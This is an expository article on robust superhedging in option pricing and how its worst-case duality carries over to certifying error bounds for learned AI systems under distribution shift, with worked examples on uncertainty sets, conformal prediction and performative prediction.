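# Robust superhedging as a template for worst-case guarantees on AI systems under distribution shift

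## How a claim is priced without trusting one model

Robust superhedging is a way of pricing a financial contract so that the seller can meet the payout under every probability model in a stated set, not just the one that best fits past data. A model here is a single probability distribution over possible price movements. The method was developed in mathematical finance in the 1990s. Guo and Obłój (2025), in *Robust Pricing and Hedging of American Options in Continuous Time*, trace its rapid growth to the 2008 financial crisis, after which errors in choosing a model became a central concern.

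Certifying a learned AI system poses a similar difficulty. The test data come from one distribution, but the data the system handles in use will come from a different one that nobody can specify beforehand. Like a price from a fitted model, an accuracy figure from the test data is sound as long as the world keeps behaving as it did. The finance papers are about asset prices, so any lesson for learned systems is an inference, and it depends on understanding exactly what the finance result guarantees.

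### Options, hedges and unknown probabilities

A claim is any contract whose payout depends on future prices. The best-known examples are options, whose payout usually depends on the price of a stock. A call option with a strike of 100 gives its holder the right to buy the stock for 100 on a fixed date. That right is worth 20 if the stock trades at 120 on that date, and nothing if it trades at 100 or less.

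Whoever sells a claim takes money now and owes the payout later. The seller can hedge by trading the underlying stock so that gains on the stock offset the payout. Fischer Black, Myron Scholes and Robert Merton built modern option pricing on this idea in 1973. If a trading rule reproduces the payout exactly, the claim must cost the same as the trading rule, because otherwise a trader could buy the cheaper of the two, sell the more expensive one and keep the difference. This riskless profit is called arbitrage, and pricing theory assumes that the market offers none.

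In most realistic models, no trading rule reproduces the payout exactly. The seller can still look for a superhedge, which is an amount of starting cash and a trading rule that together yield at least the payout in every case considered. The superhedging price is the smallest amount of starting cash for which such a rule exists.

The cases to consider depend on what the seller knows. Economists call it risk when people know the probabilities, as with a fair die, and Knightian uncertainty when they do not. The term comes from Frank Knight, who drew the distinction in 1921. Option sellers often work under Knightian uncertainty without admitting it. Cont recalls in *Model uncertainty and its impact on the pricing of derivative instruments* that Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi announced a loss of $83 million in March 1997 because its internal model had overvalued a portfolio of swaps and options on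 US interest rates. A few weeks later, NatWest Capital Markets announced a £50 million loss on a mispriced options portfolio.

Cont compares two remedies. A bank can average over several models, but it must then decide how much weight to give a model with sudden jumps relative to one with slowly drifting volatility (the size of a price's fluctuations), and it has little experience to guide that choice. Averaging is also meant to predict the price better, whereas a risk manager wants to know how bad things could get. The other remedy is to take the worst case over the models, as banks already do when they stress-test a portfolio. Cont prefers this for assessing risk, partly because it requires less of the user. Robust superhedging is also a worst-case method.

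Most of the theory relies on the martingale measure, a probability distribution under which the expected future price of the stock, given present information, equals today's price. Nobody has to believe it as a forecast. It is useful because trading the stock neither makes nor loses money on average under such a distribution, so the seller's trading drops out of the expectation.

### A stock with three possible prices

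Suppose a stock costs 100 today and will be worth 80, 100 or 120 at the end of the period, and the interest rate is zero. A call with strike 100 then pays 0, 0 or 20.

Under a martingale measure, the expected final price has to be 100. Since the middle outcome is 100, the chance of a fall to 80 must equal the chance of a rise to 120. If we call that chance p, every martingale measure has the form (p, 1 − 2p, p), with p anywhere from 0 to 1/2. The expected payout of the call is 20p, which ranges from 0 to 10.

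Ten is also enough to cover the call. The seller takes 10 in cash, borrows 40 and buys half a share for 50. At the end the seller sells the half share, repays the loan and pays the holder of the call.

| Final stock price | Value of half a share | After repaying 40 | Call pays | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 50 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 120 | 60 | 20 | 20 | 0 |

The seller needs at least 10. Suppose the seller starts with x in cash and holds h shares bought at 100. Covering the fall requires x − 20h ≥ 0, and covering the rise requires x + 20h ≥ 20. Adding these gives 2x ≥ 20, so x ≥ 10 for any h. Adding the inequalities and halving the result averages the two cases under the martingale measure, which gives each case probability p = 1/2.

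A seller who trusts a fitted model can lose money. Suppose past data suggest probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 for a fall, no change and a rise. This is the martingale measure with p = 1/4, and the seller charges the expected payout, 5. With half a share as the hedge, the seller gains 5 if the stock stays at 100 and loses 5 if it moves in either direction. The average result is zero if the model is right and a loss if the stock moves more often than the model implies. At a price of 5, any holding of shares leaves the seller with a loss in a fall, a rise or both.

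In the example, a buyer can be sure of not losing money only at a price of 0, because if the stock ends at 100, the call pays nothing and no position in the stock earns anything. *Duality formulas for robust pricing and hedging in discrete time* (Cheridito, Kupper and Tangpi, 2017) gives formulas for both the buyer's and the seller's price. In a market without trading costs or constraints, the seller's price is the largest expected payout over the martingale measures and the buyer's price is the smallest.

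At any price strictly between 0 and 10, neither the buyer nor the seller has an arbitrage. At 10 the seller has one, because selling the call and hedging as in the table risks nothing and gains 10 if the stock does not move. In *Arbitrage and Duality in Nondominated Discrete-Time Models*, Bouchard and Nutz (2013) prove the general result that the arbitrage-free prices of a claim form an open interval, unless trading can reproduce the claim exactly, in which case there is a single price.

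Allowing more possible stock prices can raise the superhedging price. If the stock can also reach 60 or 140, the call pays 40 at 140 and nothing at 60, so a distribution with half its weight on each gives an expected payout of 20. The superhedging price doubles to 20, however unlikely anyone thinks those extremes are.

### The superhedging theorem

In the example the cheapest cover and the largest expectation both came to 10. The superhedging theorem is the general form of this equality. Let f be the payout of a claim. The uncertainty set is the collection of distributions under all of which the cover must hold. Call a martingale measure consistent with the set if it gives zero probability to every event that has probability zero under all the distributions in the set. Bouchard and Nutz prove that in a market without arbitrage

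smallest x such that x + trading gains ≥ f under every model in the set = largest E_Q[f] over consistent martingale measures Q,

where E_Q[f] is the expected payout under Q. "Largest" here means the least upper bound, which no single measure need reach. On the other side, whenever the price is finite, they show that some trading rule achieves the cheapest cover.

Half of the equality has a short proof. Suppose that starting cash x and a holding of h shares cover the claim, so that x + h(S₁ − S₀) ≥ f in every case the set allows, where S₀ is the price now and S₁ the price later. Under any consistent martingale measure Q, the expected value of S₁ is S₀, so taking expectations of both sides removes the trading term and leaves x ≥ E_Q[f]. This holds for every such x and Q, so the cheapest cover costs at least as much as the largest expectation. The argument is much the same with many trading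 dates. The seller chooses each holding before seeing the next price move, so each term in the trading gains has expectation zero, given mild conditions that keep the expectations finite.

Writing down a superhedge therefore also proves an upper bound on the expected payout, and a reader can check the superhedge case by case without knowing how it was found.

The converse, that x in cash is enough if every consistent martingale measure gives an expected payout of at most x, is harder to prove. Without it, a seller would know only that at least 10 in cash is needed, and might keep searching for a hedge at 10 that does not exist. *Superreplication under Model Uncertainty in Discrete Time* (Nutz, 2013) proves a version that uses general linear pricing rules instead of martingale measures. The claims that a trader can cover starting with no cash form a convex set. Let x be the highest price that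 any admissible pricing rule gives to the claim, and suppose that the claim minus x lies outside this set. The Hahn–Banach theorem then supplies a hyperplane that separates the two. This hyperplane amounts to a pricing rule that gives every claim in the set a price of zero or less and gives the claim minus x a positive price. The rule therefore prices the claim above x, which contradicts the choice of x.

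With finitely many cases, the pricing rule is a list of nonnegative weights that sum to one, and these weights are a martingale measure. The argument needs the convex set to be closed, meaning that any limit of claims that a trader can cover for free can also be covered for free. Proving this takes most of the mathematical work. The equality is exact in the setting of Bouchard and Nutz, but it can fail for more complicated claims and trading rules.

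The right-hand side does not range over the members of the uncertainty set. In the three-price example, suppose the seller's models are the martingale measures with p between 0.2 and 0.3. The highest expected payout among those models is 6, but the seller needs 10. All three prices are possible under each model, so a superhedge has to cover the payout at all three. Its cost depends on which events the models exclude, not on the probabilities they give to other events.

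Zhang and Yang, in *Robust asset pricing and superhedging duality under model uncertainty*, found the same difference in market data that run to August 2026. At each of 317 dates between February 2000 and June 2026, they used only earlier returns to build a two-month tree of possible values for the S&P 500 index, with three branches per month, and then priced two-month options on it. The highest expected payout under the distributions that the data supported was generally below the superhedging price. They computed the superhedging price and the largest expected payout over all martingale measures separately, and the two agreed to numerical precision. When they tested the hedges on the returns that followed, the hedges fell short only in periods with returns outside the tree's fitted range, which the theorem does not cover.

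Their results also show how much the price depends on the trades available. A put option, which pays when the stock falls, cost on average 3.6% of the index level to superhedge. When Zhang and Yang barred short selling (selling borrowed stock), the figure rose to 13.6%. The average cost of a call stayed at 3.9%, because a call is hedged by buying stock. In the three-price example, the same ban raises the price of a put with strike 100 from 10 to 20, because the seller has no way to profit from a fall and must hold the whole payout in cash.

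### Under every model, or on every path

A quasi-sure guarantee has to hold under every model in a set of probability distributions. It may ignore only events that have probability zero under all of them, which mathematicians call polar. A pathwise guarantee has to hold on every trajectory in a list of possible price trajectories, with no probabilities attached. Cheridito, Kupper and Tangpi use the pathwise approach, with lists that range from a tree on which the price can only step up or down to a list that includes every nonnegative price.

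The two kinds of guarantee coincide in the three-price example. Zhang and Yang show that this holds for any finite list of cases in which each case has positive probability under some model. The guarantees also coincide when the uncertainty set contains all distributions, because that set includes those that put all their weight on a single path, so the seller cannot ignore any path.

Quasi-sure and pathwise prices can differ when the stock has a continuous range of possible prices. Obłój and Wiesel (2018), in *A unified Framework for Robust Modelling of Financial Markets in discrete time*, take a stock that costs 1, a single model under which its final price is uniform between 0 and 2, and a claim that pays 1 only if the final price is exactly 0. That event has probability zero under the model, so the quasi-sure price is 0. A pathwise seller must still cover it, which takes 1/2 in cash and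 a short position of half a share. Obłój and Wiesel prove that each approach can recover the other's results, given a suitable list of paths. In this example, removing the path that ends at 0 is enough. But the right list depends on the claim as well as the models, so a seller cannot use the same list for every claim.

An uncertainty set is dominated if every event with probability zero under some single reference distribution also has probability zero under every model in the set. Nutz notes that the superhedging problem then reduces to the classical problem with one model. Any set of distributions over finitely many outcomes is dominated, because the uniform distribution can serve as the reference. A set of distributions over infinitely many outcomes may not be dominated. Suppose the final price may be any number between 0 and 2, and for each number the set contains a model under which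 the price is certain to be that number. A reference distribution would have to give positive probability to every number in the range, but a distribution can do so for only countably many. Nutz gives an example closer to a real market, in which the seller knows only that each period's return lies in a given interval.

Such sets are nondominated, and they need their own theory because the usual proofs fail. A classical proof takes a sequence of hedges whose costs approach the lowest price and extracts a limiting hedge, using convergence theorems that assume a single reference distribution. Bouchard and Nutz list several of these tools that no longer work. They avoid the problem by first solving a single trading period with fixed starting prices, then combining the one-period solutions. Nutz's earlier proof instead uses a generalised limit whose existence does not follow from the standard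 axioms of set theory. The theory is now complete for trading at discrete dates, but as of 2025 Guo and Obłój knew of many partial results and no complete theory for continuous trading.

### Where the method came from

Superhedging is older than its robust form. In work published in 1995, Nicole El Karoui and Marie-Claire Quenez studied markets in which exact hedging is not always possible. They assumed one underlying model and defined the upper price of a claim as the smallest investment that allows a superhedge.

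Avellaneda, Levy and Paras (1994), in *Pricing and Hedging Derivative Securities in Markets with Uncertain Volatility*, weakened that assumption by letting volatility lie anywhere between two extremes. They used a tree with three branches at each step, and the example above is a one-step tree of this kind. A clearer version in continuous time replaced the manuscript the following year. Lyons (1995), in *Uncertain volatility and the risk-free synthesis of derivatives*, treated several assets at once. He observed that a seller who hedges this way will end up with an unpredictable surplus, like the 10 left over in the middle row of the table, and compared the arrangement to a "with profits" policy. He also gave the example of a barrier option, whose payout depends on whether the price crosses a set level. The highest price over all fixed volatilities is too low for this option if volatility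 can vary over time.

*Robust hedging of the lookback option* (Hobson, 1998) bounds the price of a claim that depends on the most extreme price the stock reaches. It uses only the market prices of ordinary call options, with no model of price movements. Traded options used in this way are instruments, meaning quantities with a known or bounded expectation that can go into a bound.

In the three-price example, a traded contract can lower the cost of the hedge. Suppose a contract that pays 1 if the stock ends at exactly 100 trades at 0.6. Then 1 − 2p must equal 0.6, so p is 0.2 and the call is worth exactly 4. The call's seller can also reach 4 by selling ten of these contracts, which brings in 6 today toward the original hedge's cost of 10. The ten contracts cost the seller 10 if the stock ends at 100, but the original hedge leaves a surplus of exactly 10 in that case. Guo and Obłój warn that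 without such market information, the range of possible prices can be too wide to use.

### Distribution shift

In machine learning, the source distribution corresponds to the fitted model. It produced the labelled data used to test or calibrate the learned system. The deployment distribution produces the data the system receives in use, and distribution shift is any difference between the two distributions.

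The joint distribution of an input X and its correct answer Y splits into the distribution of inputs, P(X), and the relation between input and answer, P(Y | X). In a covariate shift, P(X) changes and P(Y | X) stays the same. For example, a system that reads chest X-rays undergoes a covariate shift when a hospital with older patients adopts it, provided that any given image still calls for the same diagnosis. In a conditional shift, P(Y | X) changes, for instance because doctors adopt a stricter definition of a disease and label the same image differently. The two shifts often occur together. An engineer with enough unlabelled inputs from deployment can detect a change in P(X), but a change in P(Y | X) may leave the inputs unchanged.

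## Stating the guarantee for a deployed AI system

A change in the mix of inputs can raise a system's error rate even if the system handles each kind of input exactly as well as before. Consider a classifier, which is a learned system that assigns each input to a category. Its inputs come from three groups:

| Group | Share of source inputs | Error rate in the group | Contribution to total error |
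|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 2% | 1.8% |
| B | 8% | 20% | 1.6% |
| C | 2% | 50% | 1.0% |

The source error is the sum of the last column, 4.4%. If the deployment inputs are 50% A, 30% B and 20% C, and the error rate within each group stays the same, the total error rises to 17%. A certifier who knows nothing about the deployment mix can guarantee only an error of at most 50%, because every input might come from C. If the error rates within the groups can also change, the only safe bound is 100%, which is vacuous because it holds for any system.

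### Worst-case loss and worst-case payout

Distributionally robust optimisation is the study of decisions that minimise the largest expected loss over a set of probability distributions. In symbols, the problem is

min over x of max over P in U of E_P[ℓ(x, Z)],

where x is the decision, Z is the uncertain quantity, ℓ is the loss and U is the uncertainty set. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace the approach to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 asked how many newspapers a vendor should stock when only the mean and variance of demand are known. Among the works that began its modern form, they list papers by Bertsimas and Popescu from the early 2000s, which applied the idea to option prices.

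Someone certifying a finished system has no x left to choose, so only the inner maximum remains. This maximum has the same form as the right-hand side of the superhedging theorem, with the loss in place of the payout. Zhou, Blanchet and Glynn (2021) connect the two subjects explicitly in *Distributionally Robust Martingale Optimal Transport*. They show that the largest expected payout over martingale measures close to a set of benchmark distributions is the cost of a superhedge.

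*Sensitivity Analysis of Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Problems* (Bartl, Drapeau and colleagues, 2020) applies one formula to finance and to machine learning. The formula gives the largest expected value of a function f over all distributions within a given Wasserstein distance of a reference distribution. In its simplest version, this distance is the least average distance that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other. For a call option, f is the payout, the reference is a standard model of the stock price, and only martingale measures are considered. For a neural network, f is the prediction loss, the reference is the training distribution, and there is no martingale condition.

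Jan Obłój, a co-author of that paper, lists option pricing, investment, regression and neural-network training as cases of a single problem in his lecture slides, *Optimal Transport perspective on robustness of stochastic optimization problems to model uncertainty* (2023). Two later papers he co-authored apply the method to image classifiers. *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* (Bai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) uses it to attack them, and *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2025) uses it to train them. *Distributional Adversarial Attacks and Training in Deep Hedging* (He, Sutter and Gonon, 2025) applies similar training to neural networks that hedge options.

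These papers support the first and third rows of the table below. The other rows are inferences from the two theories.

| Pricing a claim | Certifying a learned system |
|---|---|
| Payout of the claim | Loss that the system causes |
| Superhedging price | Certified upper bound on the expected loss |
| Models in the uncertainty set | Possible deployment distributions |
| Traded options | Measurable deployment statistics |
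| Trading as prices move | Actions after deployment, such as passing an input to a person |

### Measured statistics instead of quoted prices

Suppose the error rates within the groups are fixed and at most 5% of deployment inputs come from C. Then the expected error is at most

20% + 30% × (share of inputs from C).

The overall error rate is at most 0.2 + 0.3 × the share of inputs from C, because the error rate is at most 20% in A and B and exactly 50% in C. If 5% of inputs come from C, the bound is 21.5%. The formula resembles a hedge made of 0.2 in cash and 0.3 units of a contract that pays 1 whenever an input comes from C, so the share of C is an instrument, like a traded option.

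An option has a quoted price, but the deployer has to estimate the share of C. If 50 inputs in a random sample of 1,000 come from C, the deployer can be 95% confident only that the true share is below about 6.3%. With that share, the bound rises to 21.9% and holds with 95% confidence instead of certainty.

Option prices have a milder form of the same problem. Zhou and colleagues point out that options do not trade at every strike and that buyers and sellers face different prices. They therefore let the benchmark distributions be wrong by up to a tolerance ε, which adds γ × ε to the cost of the hedge, where γ is chosen together with the hedge. The correction for C has the same form, with a tolerance of 1.3 percentage points and a multiplier of 0.3.

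Errors in the group error rates are harder to deal with. Counting inputs from C does not show whether the classifier now gets 70% of them wrong, because that requires correct answers for deployment inputs. An option's payout depends on the same stock price as the claim, but most statistics that are easy to collect in deployment describe only the inputs.

### A bound without an offsetting payout

In the three-price example, the seller of the call owns half a share, and the gain on it helps pay the holder. A deployer with the 21.5% bound owns nothing that pays out when an input from C arrives. Some deployers could buy insurance. Many can pass difficult inputs to a person, but this prevents losses rather than offsetting them.

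The certified bound is therefore a weaker guarantee than a superhedge, which covers the payout in every case. If a wrong answer counts as a loss of 1 and the classifier could be wrong on any input, the smallest constant that covers the loss in every case is the vacuous bound of 1. The 21.5% figure limits only the expected loss, so a deployer who needs money to compensate users must still hold a reserve for bad runs.

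The bound does not depend on owning anything, because it comes from taking an inequality that holds in each group and averaging both sides over the deployment mix. Bouchard and Nutz similarly conclude from their theorem that any upper bound on an expectation that holds for every martingale follows from an inequality that holds on every price path. Their result is therefore useful in probability theory even without trading.

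### Pricing measures and actual frequencies

Superhedging uses the models only to determine which events are possible. Applying this convention to the classifier would make the bound far too high. Suppose the deployer has good evidence that B will stay at 8% of inputs and C will make up between 1% and 5%. The largest expected error over these mixes is 5.8%, reached when C is at 5%. But all three groups are possible under every mix in the set. If the certifier used only that fact and had no instruments, the worst case would put every input in C, and the bound would be 50%.

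In finance, martingale measures exclude many such extremes because the stock is tradable, which fixes its expected price. Nothing restricts the set automatically for a learned system, so the certifier has to obtain every restriction from measurement or argument. The guarantee is therefore closer to distributionally robust optimisation, where the maximum is taken over a set of distributions and depends on the probabilities they assign. In return, deployment data can show that the set was wrong. If C turns out to be 12% of inputs, the 5.8% bound no longer applies, whereas a record of how often a stock rose cannot refute a pricing measure in this way.

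A worst-case bound is also a poor forecast of the loss in any particular deployment. According to *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026), existing bounds for distributionally robust methods cover either performance without a shift or the worst case over the whole set. The paper instead bounds the excess loss in the shifted environment.

### What to fix before testing

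An option contract specifies its payout and dates. A certifier has to write the equivalent terms for an AI system, and each term can change the worst-case bound.

The loss function sets how much each mistake counts. If the loss for a wrong answer stays at 1 in groups A and B but rises from 1 to 10 in group C, the expected source loss rises from 0.044 to 0.134, and group C accounts for about three quarters of the new total.

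The choice of population determines which inputs count towards the error rate. If the classifier passes every input from C to a person, its source error on the inputs it still answers is about 3.5%, but this figure leaves out the person's mistakes. A certifier may also want a separate guarantee for each group, since an overall error of 4.4% gives users in C little assurance. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much labelled data separate guarantees require. It considers a system that answers only when it seems reliable, with a true error rate of 5% on those answers and a target of at most 10%. An 80% chance of certifying one group requires 179 labelled examples. With fifty groups and a 5% limit on the chance of any false certificate, each group needs 450. If the true error rate is 9%, much closer to the target, each group needs 13,407.

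The period matters because an average over a long period can hide a month with a high error rate. Suppose the number of inputs is the same every month, and C makes up 2% of inputs for eleven months and 26% for one, with the increase coming out of A's share. The error rate is 5.4% over the year but 15.9% in that one month. The system would therefore meet a 6% limit on the yearly error rate, even though it exceeded 6% in that month.

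Finally, the certifier must decide whether the promise concerns an average, a quantile or each case. An average promise limits the expected loss. A quantile promise limits how often the loss exceeds a threshold, for example by requiring that the error rate stay below 6% on 95% of days. A promise about each case allows no exceptions, so it is usually vacuous for a fallible classifier. The certifier can also limit the average loss on the worst 5% of days. Kuhn and colleagues note that a broad class of risk measures, including this one, can be written as the largest expected loss over some set of distributions, so it fits the same theory.

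The certifier should settle all this before seeing the results. Priye and colleagues require four things to be fixed before anyone draws the certification sample: the score that decides when the system answers, the assignment of inputs to groups, the order in which the certifier tries thresholds, and the distribution the sample comes from. Redrawing the groups after seeing the errors can let a weak system pass by luck.

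### Average promises and sample-specific promises

A certificate also depends on which labelled examples were in the calibration sample. This problem arises in conformal prediction, a popular method for building prediction sets. A prediction set is a set of answers built to contain the correct one with a stated probability, called its coverage.

Suppose an engineer wants 90% coverage and has 99 labelled calibration examples. The engineer gives each example a score that is high when the classifier assigned a low probability to the correct answer, and takes the 90th smallest score as the threshold. For a new input, the prediction set contains every answer that scores no higher than the threshold. If all the examples come from the same distribution, coverage is at least 90% on average over possible calibration samples.

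But the engineer has only one calibration sample. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the exact distribution of coverage across such samples, assuming independent examples and no tied scores. Here it is a beta distribution with a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. About 46% of calibration samples give coverage below 90%, and about 6% below 85%.

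Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026) call the stronger alternative a two-level guarantee in *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*. It requires all but a small fraction of the samples that could be drawn to give the target coverage. In the example, taking the 95th smallest score instead of the 90th gives at least 90% coverage in more than 95% of samples, but makes the prediction sets larger. A certifier who approves one system on the basis of one sample needs this kind of guarantee.

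Combined with an uncertainty set U, the sample-specific promise for a bound b on the expected loss is

Pr(E_Q[ℓ] ≤ b for every Q in U) ≥ 1 − δ,

where Pr refers to the random draw of the calibration sample and δ is the accepted chance of a bad draw. The superhedging theorem has no δ because it takes the set of models as given. Sampling error enters finance too as soon as someone estimates that set from past prices.

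The guarantee applies in deployment only if U contains the deployment distribution. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out that coverage need not follow the beta distribution after a shift, so the larger threshold alone is not enough. Long and colleagues assume a known bound on the distance between the source and deployment distributions.

### Systems that change their own data

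The pricing theorem also assumes that the seller's actions don't affect which stock prices are possible, but a deployed system can change the inputs it receives. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of this effect, gives the example of loan applicants who alter their finances to get a better score from a credit model. A certificate based on pre-deployment data may then describe a population that has since changed.

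Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, restate the guarantee for the distribution that the system itself brings about. Their system has an adjustable threshold, and a higher threshold means more cautious decisions. A lender begins with a threshold so high that it approves nobody and loses nothing. It then collects data and lowers the threshold only as far as

observed loss at the new threshold + sampling margin + τ × (old threshold − new threshold) ≤ α,

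where α is the largest acceptable expected loss. The lender deploys the new threshold, collects fresh data and repeats the calculation. With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected loss stays within α at every step.

The term with τ allows for the change in applicants that the new threshold will cause. The guarantee requires τ to be larger than the fastest rate at which the loss distribution can move as the threshold changes, measured in Wasserstein distance. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this rate is usually unknown and suggest estimating its range from domain knowledge. If applicants react more strongly than the lender assumed, the guarantee can fail even if every calculation was correct.

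## Choosing which shifts the guarantee covers

A worst-case bound holds only for the distributions in the uncertainty set. The shape of the set determines which kinds of shift it contains, and its radius limits how large those shifts may be. If the shape leaves out the shift that occurs, a larger radius may not help.

### A band of volatilities

In the model of Avellaneda and colleagues, volatility may change at any time and in any way within two limits set by the seller. The seller can base these limits on the highest and lowest volatilities implied by traded option prices, or on past peaks.

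Take a one-year call with a strike of 100 on a stock that costs 100, with an interest rate of zero. If the volatility has a constant value σ, the Black–Scholes formula gives a price of

100 × (2Φ(σ/2) − 1),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The price is 3.99 at a volatility of 10% and 11.92 at 30%. A seller who knows only that the volatility will stay between 10% and 30% needs 11.92 to be sure of covering the call.

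The highest volatility is the worst one here because the payout of a call is convex, meaning that its graph bends upward. Suppose that the stock is at s and is equally likely to rise or fall by h, and let f(s) be the value of the claim at that price. The move changes the expected value by

½f(s + h) + ½f(s − h) − f(s) ≈ ½f″(s)h²,

where f″ is the curvature. Where the curvature is positive, larger moves raise the expected value, so the worst volatility is the upper limit. Where it is negative, larger moves lower the expected value, and the worst volatility is the lower limit.

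Some claims have both kinds of curvature. A call spread might pay nothing up to a stock price of 100, then rise to 20 at a price of 120 and stay there. A move of 10, equally likely up or down, raises the average payout from 0 to 5 if the stock starts at 100, but lowers it from 20 to 15 if the stock starts at 120. *Financial markets with volatility uncertainty* (2010) notes that the worst volatility for such a spread switches between the two limits at a threshold stock price. The spread costs 3.84 at a constant 10% volatility and 6.48 at a constant 30%, but its superhedging price is higher than both. A certifier who tests a learned system under a few fixed scenarios can likewise miss a worst case that switches between them.

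The band model also assumes that the stock price moves continuously, so it excludes sudden jumps no matter how wide the band is. A seller who charges 11.92 for the call starts by holding about 0.56 of a share. If the stock jumps from 100 to 130 before the seller can trade again, the hedge is worth about 28.7, but the call is worth at least 30.

With several stocks, the limits can even contradict each other. *Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods in the Uncertain Volatility Model* (Abbas-Turki, Chassagneux and colleagues, 2026) sets limits on each stock's volatility and on the correlation between each pair, and points out that with three or more stocks, there may be no set of correlations that satisfies all the limits. For example, three stocks cannot all have correlations of −0.6 with each other. A certifier who sets separate limits on many deployment statistics should likewise check that at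 least one distribution meets them all.

### Known averages and known marginals

Most work on learned systems uses the same few types of uncertainty set. *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026), for instance, builds its uncertainty sets from moment sets, divergence balls and Wasserstein balls.

A moment set contains every distribution under which certain quantities have given averages, or averages within given limits. The earlier 5% limit on inputs from group C defines a moment set, because a group's share is the average of a quantity that equals 1 for inputs from that group and 0 for all others. Moment sets allow inputs that never appeared in the source data, unless the certifier also restricts which inputs are possible.

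Moment sets tend to be very large. If a certifier knows only that documents will average 500 words, Markov's inequality limits the share with 5,000 words or more to 10%. The share reaches 10% only if a tenth of the documents have exactly 5,000 words and the others are empty. If the certifier also knows the variance, up to 11% of the data can still lie three or more standard deviations from the mean, compared with 0.3% for a normal distribution. Kuhn and colleagues observe that very different distributions can share the same moments, so moment sets always include some implausible ones.

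A certifier may instead know the distribution of each of several quantities (its marginal) but not how the quantities occur together. Suppose 10% of a hospital's X-rays are of patients over 80 and 10% come from a portable scanner. The share with both features can be anywhere from 0 to 10%. If the error rate is 50% for those X-rays and 4% for all others, the overall error rate is between 4% and 8.6%. The set allows new combinations of age and scanner but no change in either marginal. Similarly, Hobson's bound for the lookback option uses call prices at every strike, which fix the distribution of the final stock price but not the path the stock takes to get there.

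### Reweighting the source data

Group reweighting lets only the groups' shares change, as in the earlier example with groups A, B and C. This covers a hospital that starts to see more elderly patients, but not a new scanner that makes every patient's X-ray harder to read.

A certifier without reliable groups can cap the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an event in deployment divided by its probability in the source data. With a cap of κ, no event can become more than κ times as likely, so the deployment error is at most κ times the source error. Equivalently, the deployment population can be any subpopulation that makes up at least 1/κ of the source population. A cap of 5 covers every subpopulation that accounts for a fifth or more of the source data. It excludes new inputs, because anything with zero probability in the source data must also have zero probability in deployment.

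Other shapes use a single number to limit the overall difference between the source distribution P and the deployment distribution Q. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any event. It equals the smallest share of the data one would have to replace to turn P into Q. The replacements can be anything, including inputs the source never produces, so in the worst case the system makes an error on all of them. If every error has a loss of 1, a distance of 0.05 adds at most 0.05 to the expected loss. If a single error could have a loss of 1,000, it could add 50. According to Kuhn and colleagues, most of the literature uses a restricted version that allows only inputs the source can produce.

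The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of Q relative to P is the average, under Q, of the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. The chi-square divergence is the average, under P, of (likelihood ratio − 1)². A ball of either kind contains every Q whose divergence is at most the radius. These balls allow moderate changes in the frequency of many kinds of input, or a large change in the frequency of a few rare ones. Both divergences are infinite if Q gives positive probability to inputs that have zero probability under P, so a ball of any finite radius excludes such a Q. If the certifier uses the finite test set as P, the guarantee therefore covers only shifts that change the frequencies of inputs already in the test set.

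Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, built prediction sets that keep their coverage over such balls. They showed that finding the worst case reduces to a problem with two outcomes. For an error rate, the outcomes are a right and a wrong answer. If the source error is 4.4% and the deployment error is q, a KL radius of 0.1 requires

q ln(q/0.044) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/0.956) ≤ 0.1.

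The left side is 0.098 at q = 16% and 0.112 at q = 17%, so the largest possible error is about 16%. A chi-square radius of 1 requires

(q − 0.044)² / (0.044 × 0.956) ≤ 1,

which allows q to exceed 0.044 by at most the square root of 0.0421, or about 0.205.

| Uncertainty set | Calculation | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio at most 2 | 2 × 4.4% | 8.8% |
| Total variation at most 0.05 | 4.4% + 5% | 9.4% |
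| KL at most 0.1 | Solve for q | About 16% |
| Likelihood ratio at most 5 | 5 × 4.4% | 22% |
| Chi-square at most 1 | 4.4% + 20.5% | About 25% |

The table can't be used to rank the shapes, because the radii are in different units. Even radii for the same divergence may not be comparable, because definitions vary. Cauchois and colleagues include a factor of ½ in the chi-square divergence, so a radius of 1 gives a bound of 33% under their definition. The direction of the KL divergence also matters. If the divergence of P relative to Q is at most 0.1, the largest error is about 20%, and up to 9.5% of deployment inputs can be entirely new.

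It is fairer to compare the shapes when each radius is just large enough for the set to contain the same shift. The next table does this for the earlier change in the mix of groups A, B and C, which raised the error from 4.4% to 17%. It gives the radius each shape needs to include this mix and the resulting bound.

| Shape | Radius needed | Largest error, any reweighting | Largest error, only group shares change |
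|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio cap | 10 | 44% | 26% |
| Total variation | 0.40 | 44% | 24% |
| KL | 0.56 | 38% | 18% |
| Chi-square | 2.40 | 36% | 17% |

In the third column, errors can also become more common within each group. Ruling this out lowers every bound by about 20 percentage points, more than the gap between any two shapes in the same column. In this example, knowing what causes the shift lowers the bound more than choosing the best divergence does.

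### Shifts with a known structure

Group shares are one way to describe a shift by its cause. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (2022) lets the evaluator name the parts of the data-generating process that may change. In a medical example, the patients' ages and the pattern of laboratory testing change together while everything else stays fixed. Each part that changes must follow a distribution from a standard class called the exponential family. This requirement restricts continuous quantities, but discrete ones satisfy it automatically.

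Another option is to limit only the conditional shift. *Sensitivity analysis under the f-sensitivity models* (2022) places a divergence ball around the relation between input and outcome but lets the inputs shift freely, because their shift can be measured from the data. A large but measurable change in the inputs therefore doesn't require a larger radius.

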